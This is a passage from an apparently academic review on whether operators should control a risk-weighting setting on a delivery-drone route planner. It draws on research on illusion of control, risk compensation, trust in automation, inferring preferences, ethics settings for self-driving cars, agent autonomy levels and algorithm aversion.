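The threshold also depends on the cargo. For the tissue sample, with a true L of 700, the operator switches from A to B once k falls below 500/700, or about 0.71. Believing that supervision halves the losses was harmless for an ordinary parcel, but here it leads the operator to choose B, which is 6 minutes worse than A.

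Feeling in control could also encourage risk without changing anyone's estimate of the odds. Ashby proposes in *Sense of Agency and Decision Making* that a stronger sense of agency raises activity in the brain's dopamine system, which makes gains feel larger and has much less effect on losses. In Ashby's example, a coin toss pays 79 or costs 48. At first these outcomes feel like +50 and −50, so the person is indifferent to the bet. With a stronger sense of agency, they feel like +69 and −53, and the person accepts.

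For the drone, moving from B to C saves 10 minutes but adds 8 points of risk, which is equivalent to 32 minutes at a true L of 400. An operator would make that move only if saved time felt at least 3.2 times as valuable relative to a crash. In Ashby's example, which is illustrative rather than measured, the relative value of the gain rises by a factor of only 1.3. An effect of that size would leave the drone on route B. In the test with two matched operators, Ashby's theory predicts that both would estimate the danger equally, but the one with the dial would be more willing to accept it.

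### Overrating a real skill

Supervision may well prevent some crashes. If the operator can prevent three in four, the costs in the table's last column are the true ones, and C is the right choice, with a cost of 47 against 49 for B. The chance of losing the drone on C is then 3%, lower than the 4% chance on B with nobody watching. A rule against low settings would lose this operator 2 minutes a trip and protect the owners from a risk that is worth taking by their own valuation.

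People who have a skill often overrate it. Clark and Wohl note that poker players, sports bettors and stock traders do this, although their belief isn't strictly an illusion because skill does affect their results. Suppose the drone's operator prevents half the crashes but believes they prevent three quarters. They choose C, which actually takes 59 minutes, when B would have taken 53. The mistake wastes 6 minutes, compared with 22 for an operator whose supervision does nothing.

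The operator's skill may also be weakest where they most want to rely on it, in the windy gap on route C, because there may be too little time to react. If the operator can prevent three in four crashes over open country but only half of those in the gap, route B costs 49 and route C costs 59.

Operators who have the authority to step in may also not do so. Lee and See cite the pilots of an Airbus A320 who trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. We can't tell from one accident how often this happens, but these pilots were trained and had only one aircraft to watch, and the drone's operator may have several.

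This mechanism is easier to test than the illusion of control, because experimenters can compare operators' beliefs with a true figure. They could ask operators what share of faults they would catch, insert faults into simulated flights, and count how many the operators catch. If the mechanism is real, the operators who overestimate most should enter the lowest values of L, and they should raise those values after seeing their scores.

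### Spending safety on speed

Risk compensation means taking less care because a situation is safer. Its best-known theorist is the psychologist Gerald Wilde (not the Wilde of the robot-planning papers). In *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis*, Wilde (1982) argued that the accident rate ultimately depends only on the level of risk that the population accepts.

The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011) compares the way drivers regulate risk to a thermostat. Drivers compare the risk they perceive with the risk they will accept to get somewhere quickly, and speed up or slow down to close the gap. Accidents then affect how dangerous the roads seem, and the cycle repeats. In this model, if a safety measure doesn't change how much risk drivers accept, they eventually offset its benefit by taking more risks. One piece of evidence is that German taxis with anti-lock brakes had as many accidents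 as other taxis and were driven more carelessly. Another is a Finnish study that compared 548 km of highway where reflector posts had been installed with 586 km without them. Drivers went faster in the dark on the roads with posts, and the accident rate didn't fall.

O'Neill and Williams, in *Risk homeostasis hypothesis*, reject the theory. They argue that a thermostat sends a signal to a furnace, but millions of drivers get no signal that the national accident rate has dropped and they may now speed up. They also point to many studies in which airbags reduced driver deaths, and to the American road death rate per head, which fell by 26% between 1966 and 1987 and by a further 18% afterwards. They accept that drivers may respond to changes they can feel, such as better brakes or headlights. Evans, a critic of Wilde whose work is on the website Science Serving Society, likewise thinks that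 something as visible as a seat belt almost certainly affects behaviour. Neither concession implies that drivers' reactions cancel the safety benefit.

In *Risk homeostasis theory*, Hoyes, Stanton and Taylor tested the idea with 70 people in a driving simulator. The cars ahead moved at 20 to 30 miles an hour in one session and at 30 to 40 in the other, which left less time to overtake. In the more dangerous session people made fewer risky overtakes and hit fewer vehicles, which more than made up for the added danger. But they also drove faster, and faster traffic gives people less reason to overtake. Hoyes and colleagues concede that the theory could have accommodated any short-term result.

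It is therefore plausible that people partly compensate for changes they notice, but the claim that they compensate fully is not well supported. Unfortunately, a good settings screen makes changes very noticeable. If it shows each route's chance of loss, the operator gets the feedback that O'Neill and Williams say drivers lack.

Suppose an upgrade to the drone cuts the chance of loss on every route to a third of what it was. Route B now has a 1.3% chance of loss and a cost of 50.3 at the true L of 400, while C has a 4% chance and a cost of 51. An operator who weighs time against loss as before will stay with B and keep the whole safety gain. An operator who is still comfortable with a 4% risk will move to C, giving up the whole gain for speed. Only the move to C would support Wilde's theory, and here it would raise the cost by less than a minute.

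A planner with a risk limit would make the same move even if nobody changed their behaviour. Under a 4% limit, it takes B before the upgrade and C afterwards, because the upgrade brings C's risk within the limit. Whether an operator or a designer chose the limit, someone has to reconsider it after every safety improvement.

### Trust and exposure

Advocates of operator control hope that it will increase trust, but more trust could also lead to more risk-taking. In the model in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, and it leads to risk-taking when combined with a judgement of how risky the situation is. *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Trust Propensity* (Colquitt, Scott and LePine), a meta-analysis of 132 samples, treats risk-taking as the most direct behavioural result of trust.

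If the dial makes the drone's operator trust the planner more, the operator may check fewer routes or take on more flights at once. Neither changes L, so the added exposure wouldn't show in the planner's choice of route. The extra trust does harm only if it is unwarranted.

The argument needs several steps that the research on people doesn't supply. Mayer and colleagues restrict their definition of trust to parties who seem to act with a will of their own. Lee and See extend trust to machines, but trusting a machine doesn't always lead people to use it. Control can also take the place of trust, since Mayer and colleagues observe that people cooperate with those they distrust when an outside mechanism keeps the other party in check. An operator might rely on the planner more because having control over its settings makes the situation look less risky, and a trust questionnaire would not detect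 this effect.

Operators may also lower L because they distrust the planner's risk estimates, so a fair test would measure that distrust separately and count how often they check the planner's work. If giving operators control over L raised their trust but they kept checking just as often, that result would count against this part of the case.

### Who pays for a crash

An operator who judges the odds correctly can still choose too much risk if someone else bears the loss. Drivers who speed, for example, save their own time but put pedestrians and cyclists in more danger (Medical Xpress, 2023). Suppose the drone's operator gets the full benefit of every minute saved, perhaps through a bonus, but a crash brings only a reprimand that feels a quarter as bad as the owners' loss. The operator enters 100 and the planner picks C. The owners see only the setting, so they can't tell whether it reflects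 these incentives or a sincere belief that supervision prevents three crashes in four.

Making operators share the cost of lost drones could show whether an operator sets L too low out of self-interest or overconfidence. The self-interested operator would raise L without changing their estimate of the danger, while the overconfident one would still underestimate the risk. Incentives can also produce too much caution. An operator who would be fired for a crash and never hears about late parcels has reason to set L above 500 and fly route A every time, which wastes 3 minutes a trip.

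Owners who worry that operators will take too much risk could change operators' pay instead of restricting their control over the planner's settings. The ILO Encyclopaedia cites reviews in which rewards for accident-free work generally improved safety. The one known side effect was under-reporting of minor accidents. Operators could similarly leave near misses unreported, since these are easier to hide than a lost drone.

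### The designer's risk tolerance

Supporters of operator control mainly reply that somebody has to choose L. A designer's fixed value also reflects somebody's tolerance for risk, and designers can make the same mistakes as operators because they chose the number themselves, know the software well, and work for a company that may profit from fast deliveries without paying for every crash. Designers do choose without the pressure of a late parcel and with records from many flights. One fixed number is also easier for others to inspect than the values each operator enters on each shift, but a mistake in it affects every trip.

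Operator control can do better or worse than a fixed setting. Suppose one trip in ten carries a tissue sample, with a true L of 700, and the rest carry ordinary parcels. With L fixed at 400, the drone always flies B. An operator with accurate beliefs saves 6 minutes on each sample trip and nothing on the others, an average of 0.6 minutes per trip. An operator who wrongly believes that supervision cuts losses to a quarter enters 175 for the samples, which still gives B, and loses 22 minutes on every ordinary trip, an average of 19.8 minutes over all trips. If everyone else had accurate beliefs, giving operators the dial would improve the average result only if fewer than about 1 in 34 were this overconfident.

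If the designer had fixed L at 100, however, every trip would use route C. Even the overconfident operator would do better than that fixed setting, because they would at least send the tissue samples by route B, at a true cost of 73 instead of 119.

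## The case for limited or learned settings

A designer who fixes L at 100 sends every parcel through the windy gap, and an overconfident operator with a free dial can do the same. People who take the middle position accept that a setting may have to change on the day, but they want the organisation or the software to decide its limits, starting point or value. Their proposals range from a limit on the dial to a planner that works out the operator's priorities without a dial.

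### Bounds and coarse options

The simplest proposal is to limit the values an operator can choose. Suppose the drone's owners would accept any L between 150 and 450 for an ordinary parcel, and they build those limits into the software. An operator who wrongly believes that supervision prevents three out of four crashes enters 100, but the software sets L to 150. The planner then flies route B instead of C, which saves 22 minutes a trip. But the upper limit also stops the operator from raising L to 700 for a tissue sample, and that restriction wastes 6 minutes. The limits have to allow for unusual cargo as well as ordinary parcels.

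Even with a lower bound on L, the planner only penalises risk, so with L at 150 it will still take route C if a festival closes route B. Owners who never want to accept a 12% chance of loss should also cap the risk itself, for example at 5%, and let the operator adjust L under that cap.

The main objection to bounds is that they can block the right setting in an emergency. Suppose the parcel is antivenom and each minute of delay matters 20 times as much as usual. In ordinary minutes, the total for B is now 916 (20 × 45, plus 16 for the risk to the drone) and the total for C is 748, so the cap adds 168. Each time the cap stops an overconfident operator from sending an ordinary parcel by C, it saves 22 minutes. To be worthwhile, it therefore has to prevent at least eight such mistakes for every emergency in which it blocks C. The owners could let a second person lift the cap, but that helps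 only if permission arrives within 8.4 minutes.

Coarse options replace the dial with a few named choices, as the checkboxes did in the unmanned-vehicle simulator. The drone's panel might have three buttons, "urgent", "ordinary" and "irreplaceable", which set L to 100, 400 and 700 and produce routes C, B and A. The operator can no longer triple the risk by nudging L from 130 to 120, and doesn't have to turn knowledge about the cargo into a number. The buttons also make mistakes easier to find. An L of 100 could reflect urgent cargo, overconfidence or a bonus for speed, but anyone can check whether a parcel marked "urgent" was urgent. But an operator worried about gusts has no suitable button and may press "irreplaceable" to get the safer route.

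### Previews

A preview shows what a new setting would do before it takes effect. If the operator lowers L from 130 to 120, the screen could show the 10 minutes saved, the new 12% chance of loss, and the odds of surviving 20 such trips.

This would catch an operator who didn't know that such a small change mattered. It would help less with an operator who believes supervision prevents three crashes in four, because that person will read 12% as 3%. A preview also has to cover more than the next flight. If the gap between the hills is closed today, lowering L to 120 leaves the drone on route B and the preview shows no change, but the planner will switch to C when the gap reopens tomorrow. Running the new value over the past month's flights would reveal the switch.

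### A planner that infers the operator's priorities

A planner can estimate a setting from what the operator does instead of asking for a number. Inverse reinforcement learning searches for the weights that would make a person's actions sensible, the reverse of ordinary planning, which searches for the best action given a set of weights.

Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, used this method in a simulated military search. A soldier goes through a town looking for gunmen, and a robot advises at each site whether to send in an armoured vehicle first. The vehicle protects the soldier's health but takes time. The unknown is the person's health weight, a number between 0 and 1, and whatever remains is the weight on time. The robot estimates it like this:

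1. It starts with a prior, which is a probability for each possible health weight before it has seen the person do anything.
2. For each possible weight, it calculates how likely a person with that weight would be to follow its advice. The model assumes that people follow advice with a probability equal to their trust. Otherwise they choose for themselves, usually but not always picking the option that is better by their own weights.
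3. When the person acts, it multiplies the probability of each weight by the likelihood of that action and rescales the results to add up to 1.
4. It takes the average as its estimate, and repeats the process at the next site.

The drone's planner could do the same with L. Suppose it starts by assigning equal probability to 100 and 400, so its estimate is 250 and it proposes route B. The operator rejects B and picks C. If someone with an L of 100 would do that 60% of the time and someone with an L of 400 only 10% of the time, the probability of 100 rises to 86% and the estimate falls to 143. The planner still proposes B. When the operator picks C again, the estimate falls to 108, and from then on the planner proposes C.

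A planner learns less about an operator's weights when the operator trusts it more. Suppose two people have different weights and, deciding alone, would choose the advised action 80% and 20% of the time. If their trust is 0.9, they accept the advice 98% and 92% of the time, so the planner learns almost nothing from an acceptance. A rejection is four times as likely from the second person, whatever the level of trust. If an operator approves everything, the planner's estimate of their weights therefore stays close to its prior.

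### When alignment helped trust

Bhat and colleagues first simulated people who weighted health and time differently. A mismatch between the person's weights and the robot's reduced trust only a little when 30% of sites held a threat, but much more when 70% did. They then compared a robot that adopted its estimate of the person's weights with one that kept its health weight at 0.5. Simulated people who cared more about time trusted the two robots about equally. Those who cared more about health lost trust in the fixed robot because of its risky advice, but kept trusting the adaptive one. This follows largely from the model, in which trust rises when the advice turns out well by the person's own weights and falls when it doesn't.

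In simulation, trust was low when the person and robot were both extremely cautious, even though their weights matched. The robot recommended what was best on average, but the person judged it by what happened, and at most sites in a fairly safe town the armoured vehicle turned out to be unnecessary. The drone's operator could similarly lose trust in a planner that keeps choosing route A, because route B gets through 96% of the time.

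In the human study, 24 students at the University of Michigan each played three missions of 40 sites, 23 of which held a threat. Sending the vehicle took about 15 seconds, and meeting a gunman without it reduced health by 5 points. One robot kept fixed weights, another learned the person's weights but kept optimising for its own, and a third learned the person's weights and adopted them. The learning started from a uniform prior, which treats every weight as equally likely.

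*Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat and Shi, 2023) reports this study and another with 30 students, in which the learning started from a prior based on earlier players' choices. The table leaves out the robot that learned without adapting, which scored close to the fixed robot on trust in both studies.

| | Informed prior, fixed | Informed prior, adaptive | Uniform prior, fixed | Uniform prior, adaptive |
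|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| Advice followed, out of 40 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 28.2 | 35.6 |
| Willingness to rely (1 to 7) | 4.34 | 3.70 | 2.16 | 3.58 |
| Workload | 36.9 | 39.0 | 38.2 | 31.1 |
| Performance | 61.5 | 55.8 | 45.9 | 51.6 |

When the robot started with a uniform prior, adapting raised trust and willingness to rely on it and reduced workload. With an informed prior, people were less willing to rely on the adaptive robot than on the fixed one, and no other difference was significant. Bhat and Shi suggest that the adaptive robot's small adjustments made it less predictable. Performance did not differ significantly in either study.

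So alignment improved trust when the risk was high and the robot had no good initial estimate of people's priorities. Participants in the study with the informed prior trusted the fixed robot at least as much as participants in the other study trusted the adaptive one. The two studies used different people, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a default based on previous operators' choices may make learning unnecessary. All the participants were students from one university, though, and a default will fit less well where operators or jobs vary more.

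The performance results are weak evidence about whether the adaptive robot gave better advice. The participants made the final decision, and Bhat and colleagues think the threat estimates and search times on the screen were usually enough for them to decide without the robot. If so, showing people the consequences mattered more than whose weights the robot used. The weights would matter more in a planner that carries out its own plans. The score also combined health and time according to each player's stated preference, so it couldn't be used to tell whether that preference was too bold.

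### Learning the operator's mistakes

That last problem is the strongest objection to learned settings. Suppose an operator's true L is 400, but they wrongly believe that supervision prevents three out of four crashes. They will make the same choices as someone whose true L is 100. The planner learns only from these choices, so it sets L to 100 and starts proposing route C. The operator may then take the proposal as independent evidence that C is sensible.

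The method allows for mistakes but assumes they are random. In simulations summarised by Bhat and Shi, Milli and colleagues found that when people don't act rationally, a robot does better to act on an estimate of their underlying preferences than to follow their orders directly. Estimating preferences works if an operator sometimes picks C by accident, because the accidents average out. But overconfidence pushes every choice in the same direction, so more data only makes the planner more certain of the wrong value.

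Bhat and colleagues accept that a person's own values may not be best for the task, and suggest looking for a middle ground between full alignment and none. For the drone, the owners could bound the learned L. They could also ask operators to estimate the chance of a crash on each route, so that the planner could distinguish an urgent parcel from a mistaken belief about supervision.

### Ceding the decision

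Operators may also prefer not to decide. Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues tested this with 24 people in a mock factory (*Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*). Each participant worked with a robot and a human assistant to assemble a Lego model from eight kits of parts. All three could fetch kits, but only the humans could build. In one round the participant assigned all the tasks. In another the participant chose their own tasks and the robot assigned the rest, and in a third the robot assigned them all. The robot always decided the order of the work.

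| Who assigned the tasks | Seconds spent scheduling | Seconds spent assembling |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | 30 | 520 |
| Shared | 108 | 564 |
| Participant | 315 | 582 |

The job took a little over nine minutes when the robot assigned the tasks and almost 15 when the participant did. Participants were most willing to work with the robot again if it assigned every task and least willing if they had to assign every task themselves, although Gombolay and colleagues had expected people to like sharing control best. Some participants disliked leaving the assignments to the robot, including one who wrote that there was "something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers".

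When participants had a say, they gave themselves 11 to 12% more work than the robot had given them. Gombolay and colleagues connect this with the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own tasks will take. In a second experiment, a human colleague replaced the robot and pretended to draw up the schedule, which the same software actually produced. Participants who chose their own tasks then took on about 11% less work than the software would have assigned them. Their preference for giving up control was also much weaker and appeared in only two of the questions.

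These results are better evidence against making people search for a schedule than against letting them set priorities. Everyone had the same goal, the software had data on how long each person took, and participants had no private information about what mattered, so an algorithm was well suited to finding an efficient schedule. The drone's operator leaves that search to the planner and specifies only how bad a loss would be. Gombolay and colleagues also note that their participants were students and young professionals who worked with the robot for a single 90-minute session and did not risk losing a job to it.

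The scheduling times do apply to settings, because deliberation can delay the flight. At an L of 400, route B is only 3 minutes better than route A, so an operator who delays the flight by 5 minutes to choose between them loses more than the right choice can save.

### Who should choose a car's ethics setting

Ceding the decision is harder to defend when it concerns whose life to put at risk. Philosophers and lawyers have debated this for self-driving cars in unavoidable crashes, where the only choice left is who is harmed. In *The Ethical Knob*, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) explore a control that lets the passenger make that choice. Its simplest version has three positions: altruistic, which puts other people first; impartial, which counts everyone equally; and egoistic, which puts the passengers first.

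Part of their argument is that if manufacturers chose the settings instead, competition for buyers would lead them to protect passengers at pedestrians' expense. If the state required impartial cars, many people might refuse to use them and lose the other safety benefits. The law also treats people in danger differently from others. A driver who kills a pedestrian to stay alive may be able to plead necessity, but it is doubtful that a programmer could.

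A weight like L is a finer version of the knob. At a setting of 0.6, the passenger's life counts for 0.6 and a pedestrian's for 0.4. If swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger and going straight has a 90% chance of killing the pedestrian, the car compares 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 with 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 and swerves, because swerving has the lower weighted risk. If the danger to the pedestrian is 70%, going straight scores 0.28 and the car goes straight, although a car that weighted both lives equally would still swerve.

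Contissa and colleagues want to limit the passenger's choice. With the knob at 0.95, the car would kill a pedestrian for certain to spare its passenger a 10% risk of death. With a limit of 0.9, it would swerve instead. They think each legal system would have to decide how much selfishness to accept, and that a manufacturer whose knob allowed an illegal setting would be liable along with the passenger. They also expect insurers to charge more for egoistic settings, which would make passengers pay for some of the risk they impose.

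Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue that the state should instead require the same setting in every car: "Minimize the harm for all people affected!" According to Bracanović's *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, their reason is that personal settings create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by acting selfishly, whatever the others do, but everyone does worse if they all act that way.

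Pan (2022), in *Autonomous cars*, a set of slides on their paper, gives an example with three people in two cars. Suppose one person is alone, the other two are together, and everyone in one of the cars will die. If each car protects its own passengers and either is equally likely to be the one that chooses, an average of 1.5 people die. If both cars must minimise deaths, the person travelling alone dies and the other two live. Assuming that each person is equally likely to be the one alone, an individual's chance of dying is as follows:

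| Your car's setting | Other cars minimise deaths | Other cars protect their own passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Minimises deaths | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Protects you | 1/6 | 1/2 |

A selfish setting lowers your own risk by 1/6 whatever others choose, so everyone has a reason to choose it. But if everyone does, each person's risk is 1/2, compared with 1/3 if nobody does. Nobody can fix this by changing only their own setting, which is why Gogoll and Müller call for state intervention.

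The argument is sound for people who have already decided to travel in these cars, but it doesn't address the worry that a compulsory setting would deter people from using them. If self-driving cars prevent many ordinary crashes, and unavoidable dilemmas are rare, even a small number of refusals could lead to more deaths than the rule prevents.

Bracanović rejects both sides and argues that cars should have no rule for choosing one life over another. In this view, a selfish setting treats other people merely as a means, and a compulsory one takes a moral decision away from the individual. A German government ethics commission likewise warned of a paternalistic state that prescribes the "correct" choice. But a route planner can't avoid the trade-off. Whenever the drone flies B instead of A, it takes on 3 points of extra risk to save 15 minutes, even if no one has set L.

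The prisoner's dilemma supports compulsory limits mainly where one person's setting endangers others. Owners who risk only their own drone have no such conflict. But if the drone might fall on people, a company with a bold setting can deliver faster than its rivals while residents bear the risk, and the rivals then have a reason to choose bold settings too. This is a reason for a common cap on danger to the public, with the owners or the operator free to choose L within that cap.

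### Choosing when the machine must ask

Operators can also help decide when the machine must stop and ask them. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes this for AI agents, software that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing code. It defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A consultant reviews the agent's plan and can ask for changes before work starts. An approver can see the plan but not influence it, and can specify beforehand which actions need permission, such as anything involving a login screen. An observer can only watch or switch the agent off.

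Feng and colleagues also propose an upper bound that the user doesn't control. A developer would submit an agent to an outside body, which would test it and issue a certificate stating the highest level at which the agent may operate. If the developer gave the agent new tools or moved it to a new environment, the certificate would need renewing.

For the drone, the operator or the owners could require approval for any route with more than a 5% chance of loss. The drone could take routes A, B and D without asking, but would need approval for C. Unlike a hard cap, this lets the antivenom through as soon as someone approves the route. An overconfident operator could still approve C for an ordinary parcel, but would have to do so each time instead of changing L once and forgetting about it.

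Feng and colleagues worry that users who get many requests will approve them without thinking, and that it may be hard for an agent to recognise which actions are serious enough to need approval. The second problem also affects the drone's threshold, because it relies on the planner's own risk estimates. If the planner puts the risk on route C at 4% when it is actually 12%, the drone flies into the gap without requesting approval.

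## Whether control over settings raises trust, and whether the trust is deserved

If the planner estimates the risk on route C at 4% when it is actually 12%, the operator should trust it less. But letting the operator adjust the planner's settings may still raise trust, because people are often more willing to use a machine's output when they have some say in it. Most experiments test only whether control raises trust, not whether it makes trust better calibrated.

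Control over settings can make operators rely on planners more without making that reliance more deserved. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of all planners are reliable and operators can't tell which. Operators use 50% of both the reliable and the unreliable planners when they can't change the settings, and 75% of each when they can. Reliance has risen by half, but operators still make the right decision (using a reliable planner or refusing an unreliable one) only half the time. If 90% of planners are reliable, the same increase in use raises the share of right decisions from 50% to 70%, although operators are no better at telling good planners from bad. An experiment that gives everyone a good algorithm can therefore show that control improves results, but not that it improves calibration.

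### Forecasts that people may change

Apart from some confidence ratings in the unmanned-vehicle experiments, most of the evidence on control and trust comes from studies of forecasting. People often stop using an algorithm once they know it makes mistakes, even if they make bigger ones themselves. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether letting people change an algorithm's forecasts would reduce this aversion.

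In their first experiment, 288 people in a university laboratory estimated the percentile ranks of 20 real high school students on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. They could also use a statistical model built from the records of thousands of students, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Participants earned a $5 bonus if their average error was 5 percentiles or less, and $1 less for each additional 5 percentiles of error. Most had to decide at the start whether to use the model for all 20 students or rely on their own estimates.

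Only 32% of people chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, compared with 76% of those who could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% of those who could replace 10 of the 20 forecasts with their own. A fourth group saw all the model's forecasts and could use them however they liked. All three groups with some control made smaller errors and earned more money than the group with none.

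The second experiment, with 816 people online, tested how much control they needed.

| Largest permitted change (percentiles) | Share who chose the model | Average change by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | n/a |
| 2 | 68% | 1.33 |
| 5 | 71% | 2.61 |
| 10 | 71% | 5.00 |

Cutting the permitted change from 10 percentiles to 2 made no detectable difference to how many people chose the model, and people didn't use all the freedom they had. The average error was 17.5 percentiles, so a change of 2 could remove only about a ninth of it, even if every change were in the right direction. People who wanted control to correct the model's mistakes should have cared more about the limit. Dietvorst and colleagues, who tested no limits below 2 or above 10, conclude that people want some control over the outcome but don't particularly want more.

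The choice to use the model measures behaviour, with money at stake. The third experiment, with 818 people, also collected ratings. The experimenters assigned each participant a method for making ten forecasts: using the model unchanged, adjusting its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, or adjusting them freely. People who could adjust the forecasts were more satisfied with their method, but not significantly more confident that it had performed well. All participants then learned how large their errors had been and chose a method for ten more forecasts. Of those who had been able to adjust the model's forecasts, 30% chose to use the model unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had been forced to use it unchanged.

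That result may not show that having control leads people to respect a good model, because the people who had been forced to use the model had made no forecasts of their own and so had no feedback on how well they would have done. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that this may have contributed to these participants' preference for their own judgement.

### Why the forecasts improved

The adjustments did little to improve accuracy. In the first round of the third experiment, people who could change the forecasts freely did significantly worse than those who could not change them, while people with the 10-percentile limit did about as well as the model. In the second round, average errors were 17.9 percentiles for people who chose limited adjustment, 18.2 for those who used the model unchanged, 20.3 for those who adjusted it freely and 24.5 for those who used their own forecasts. Control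 improved results in the first two experiments because it led more people to use the model, which forecast better than they did.

That benefit depends on what the operator would do otherwise. A person who supervises several drones probably has no time to plan the routes by hand, so they will use the planner with or without a dial. Control over L then can't improve results by making them more willing to use the planner, and its value depends on whether their changes to L are good ones. Dietvorst and colleagues note that larger adjustments may help when forecasters have important information that the algorithm lacks, which is also the main argument for giving operators a dial.

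These experiments also do not show that control makes people more discerning, because everyone received the same moderately good model. In a supplementary study with 2,014 people, permission to change forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share who chose the algorithm from 46% to 69%. It also raised the share who chose another person's forecasts from 21% to 41%, so the effect is not specific to software. This study did not test calibration either, because participants believed that both sources had the same average error. Such a test would need one source that deserved less trust than the other.

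Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, found a similar effect with a different task. They asked 280 people to predict hourly bike rentals from the weather and the time, with help from a model that was off by about 80 bikes on average. When people could adjust the model's predictions by up to 50 bikes, 74% chose to use it, compared with 51% when they couldn't. The average error was 110 bikes in the group that could adjust predictions and 128 in the group that couldn't. It was 100 in a third group, whose members saw every prediction and could change it freely.

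Half of the participants also saw graphs of how each factor affected the model's predictions. Among people who had to choose whether to use the model, 64% of those who had seen the graphs chose it and 60% of those who hadn't, which is not a significant difference. Permission to change the output raised reliance without explaining anything, while the graphs had little effect. This gives little support to the hope, held by supporters of operator control, that settings will raise trust by showing how the planner works. But people saw the graphs only once, before they knew that they would have to choose, and they might learn more from a dial that redraws the route each time they turn it.

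Of the 280 participants, 68 beat the model, and all but one of them had seen its predictions. Bohlen and colleagues take this as a sign that people can find and correct a model's weaknesses. Luck probably explains some of it, because over 20 predictions a person who makes small random changes to the model's predictions will sometimes beat it.

### Changing the output or changing the method

Adjusting a forecast is like redrawing part of the drone's route, so the results so far apply more directly to overrides than to settings. *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration* distinguishes outcome control, the ability to appeal or modify a model's predictions, from process control, which is control over how the tool is developed. Changing L is closer to process control, because the operator changes how the planner chooses and then accepts what it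 produces.

Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in a paper also called *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, compared process control with outcome control in online experiments. Letting people choose the algorithm that would learn from the data made them more willing to use the resulting model, but letting them change its inputs did not. People who had both kinds of control were no more willing to use the model than people who had only one. The experiments only partly confirmed the earlier findings on outcome control, and Cheng and Chouldechova note problems with reproducing them.

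A laboratory experiment in Germany tested something closer to a planner's settings, because some participants could change a weight. In 2021, 157 students forecast a share price over ten rounds. The price depended on four factors and random noise, and the students could base their pay on their own forecasts or on a computer's. One group could not influence the computer. Another could adjust each of the computer's forecasts by up to €5. The third could choose once, from four options, how heavily the computer weighted market sentiment, which was one of the four factors.

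| Influence over the computer | Share who chose it | Average forecast error in the group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | €16.18 |
| Moving each forecast by up to €5 | 69% | €15.14 |
| Choosing the weight on sentiment | 58% | €15.15 |

Letting students adjust the computer's forecasts significantly increased their use of it, but letting them choose the weight given to sentiment did not. The researchers advise companies to let customers influence an algorithm's output and not its configuration. The data do not fully support this advice. With about 52 people in each group, the result for the weight is compatible with effects ranging from a 5-point fall in use to a 33-point rise. The 11-point gap between choosing the weight and adjusting the forecasts could also easily be due to chance. Students had little reason to value control over the weight, because they had been told that sentiment affected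 the price only moderately. The average error was as low in the group that could choose the weight as in the group that could adjust the forecasts.

A forecaster's weight also differs from a planner's. How strongly sentiment affects a share price is a matter of fact, and the students had no special knowledge of it. The cost of losing a parcel depends partly on what the owners want, which the operator may know more about than the designer. Choosing the weight on sentiment is therefore more like changing the planner's estimate of wind damage than like changing L. People may care more about a setting that expresses their priorities, but neither experiment tested this.

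Control over settings might also reduce the urge to override the planner. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) cites earlier research in which control over a forecasting model and its parameters increased satisfaction and led people to make fewer adjustments afterwards. It adds that people don't always pick the best model but are often good at avoiding the worst. In the drone example, an operator who avoids the worst settings would rarely leave L at 100 for an ordinary parcel. However, fewer overrides are an improvement only if the planner was right, and an operator who chooses L and then stops checking the routes would also override less.

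### Settings that do nothing

People can also feel better about a system because of settings that have no effect. In *The Illusion of Control: Placebo Effects of Control Settings*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) found that viewers were more satisfied with a social media feed when it had control settings, whether or not the settings worked. When the feed didn't do what they expected, viewers often blamed themselves, even if the controls worked at random.

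The second finding matters for calibration, even though satisfaction is not the same as trust. People learn how far to trust a machine partly from its failures, and they learn less if they blame themselves for those failures. Suppose the planner underestimates the risk on route B and the drone crashes. An operator with no settings can blame only the planner or bad luck, but one who chose L may conclude that they should have set it higher and continue to believe the planner's risk estimates.

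Turning a working dial often doesn't change the planner's choice. If the planner has only routes A, B and C to choose from, for instance, it picks route B for every L between 150 and 450. If people care as little about the size of their influence as they did in the forecasting experiments, a dial limited to that range could still make them more willing to use the planner. The planner would be no more reliable, so the extra trust would be undeserved.

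The German researchers suggest investigating whether an illusion of control would persuade people to use an algorithm without letting them make its forecasts worse. That could improve results when the algorithm forecasts better than people do. With a planner it could be harmful, because the operator may have important information to give it. For example, if an operator marks a tissue sample as "irreplaceable" with a button that isn't connected, the planner takes route B instead of A, and the operator sees no reason to step in because they think they have already dealt with the problem.

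A preview that showed operators when a settings change would have no effect might make them less satisfied, but it would keep them from relying on that change.

To find out how much of the added trust is a placebo effect, researchers could give one group of operators a working dial, another a disconnected one, and a third no dial. Each group would use the planner both when its risk estimates were right and when they were badly wrong. If the two dials raised reliance equally in both conditions, the extra trust would not depend on the planner's quality. A working dial would improve calibration only if it helped operators rely less on the wrong estimates or more on the right ones.

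### Taking part in an agent's plan

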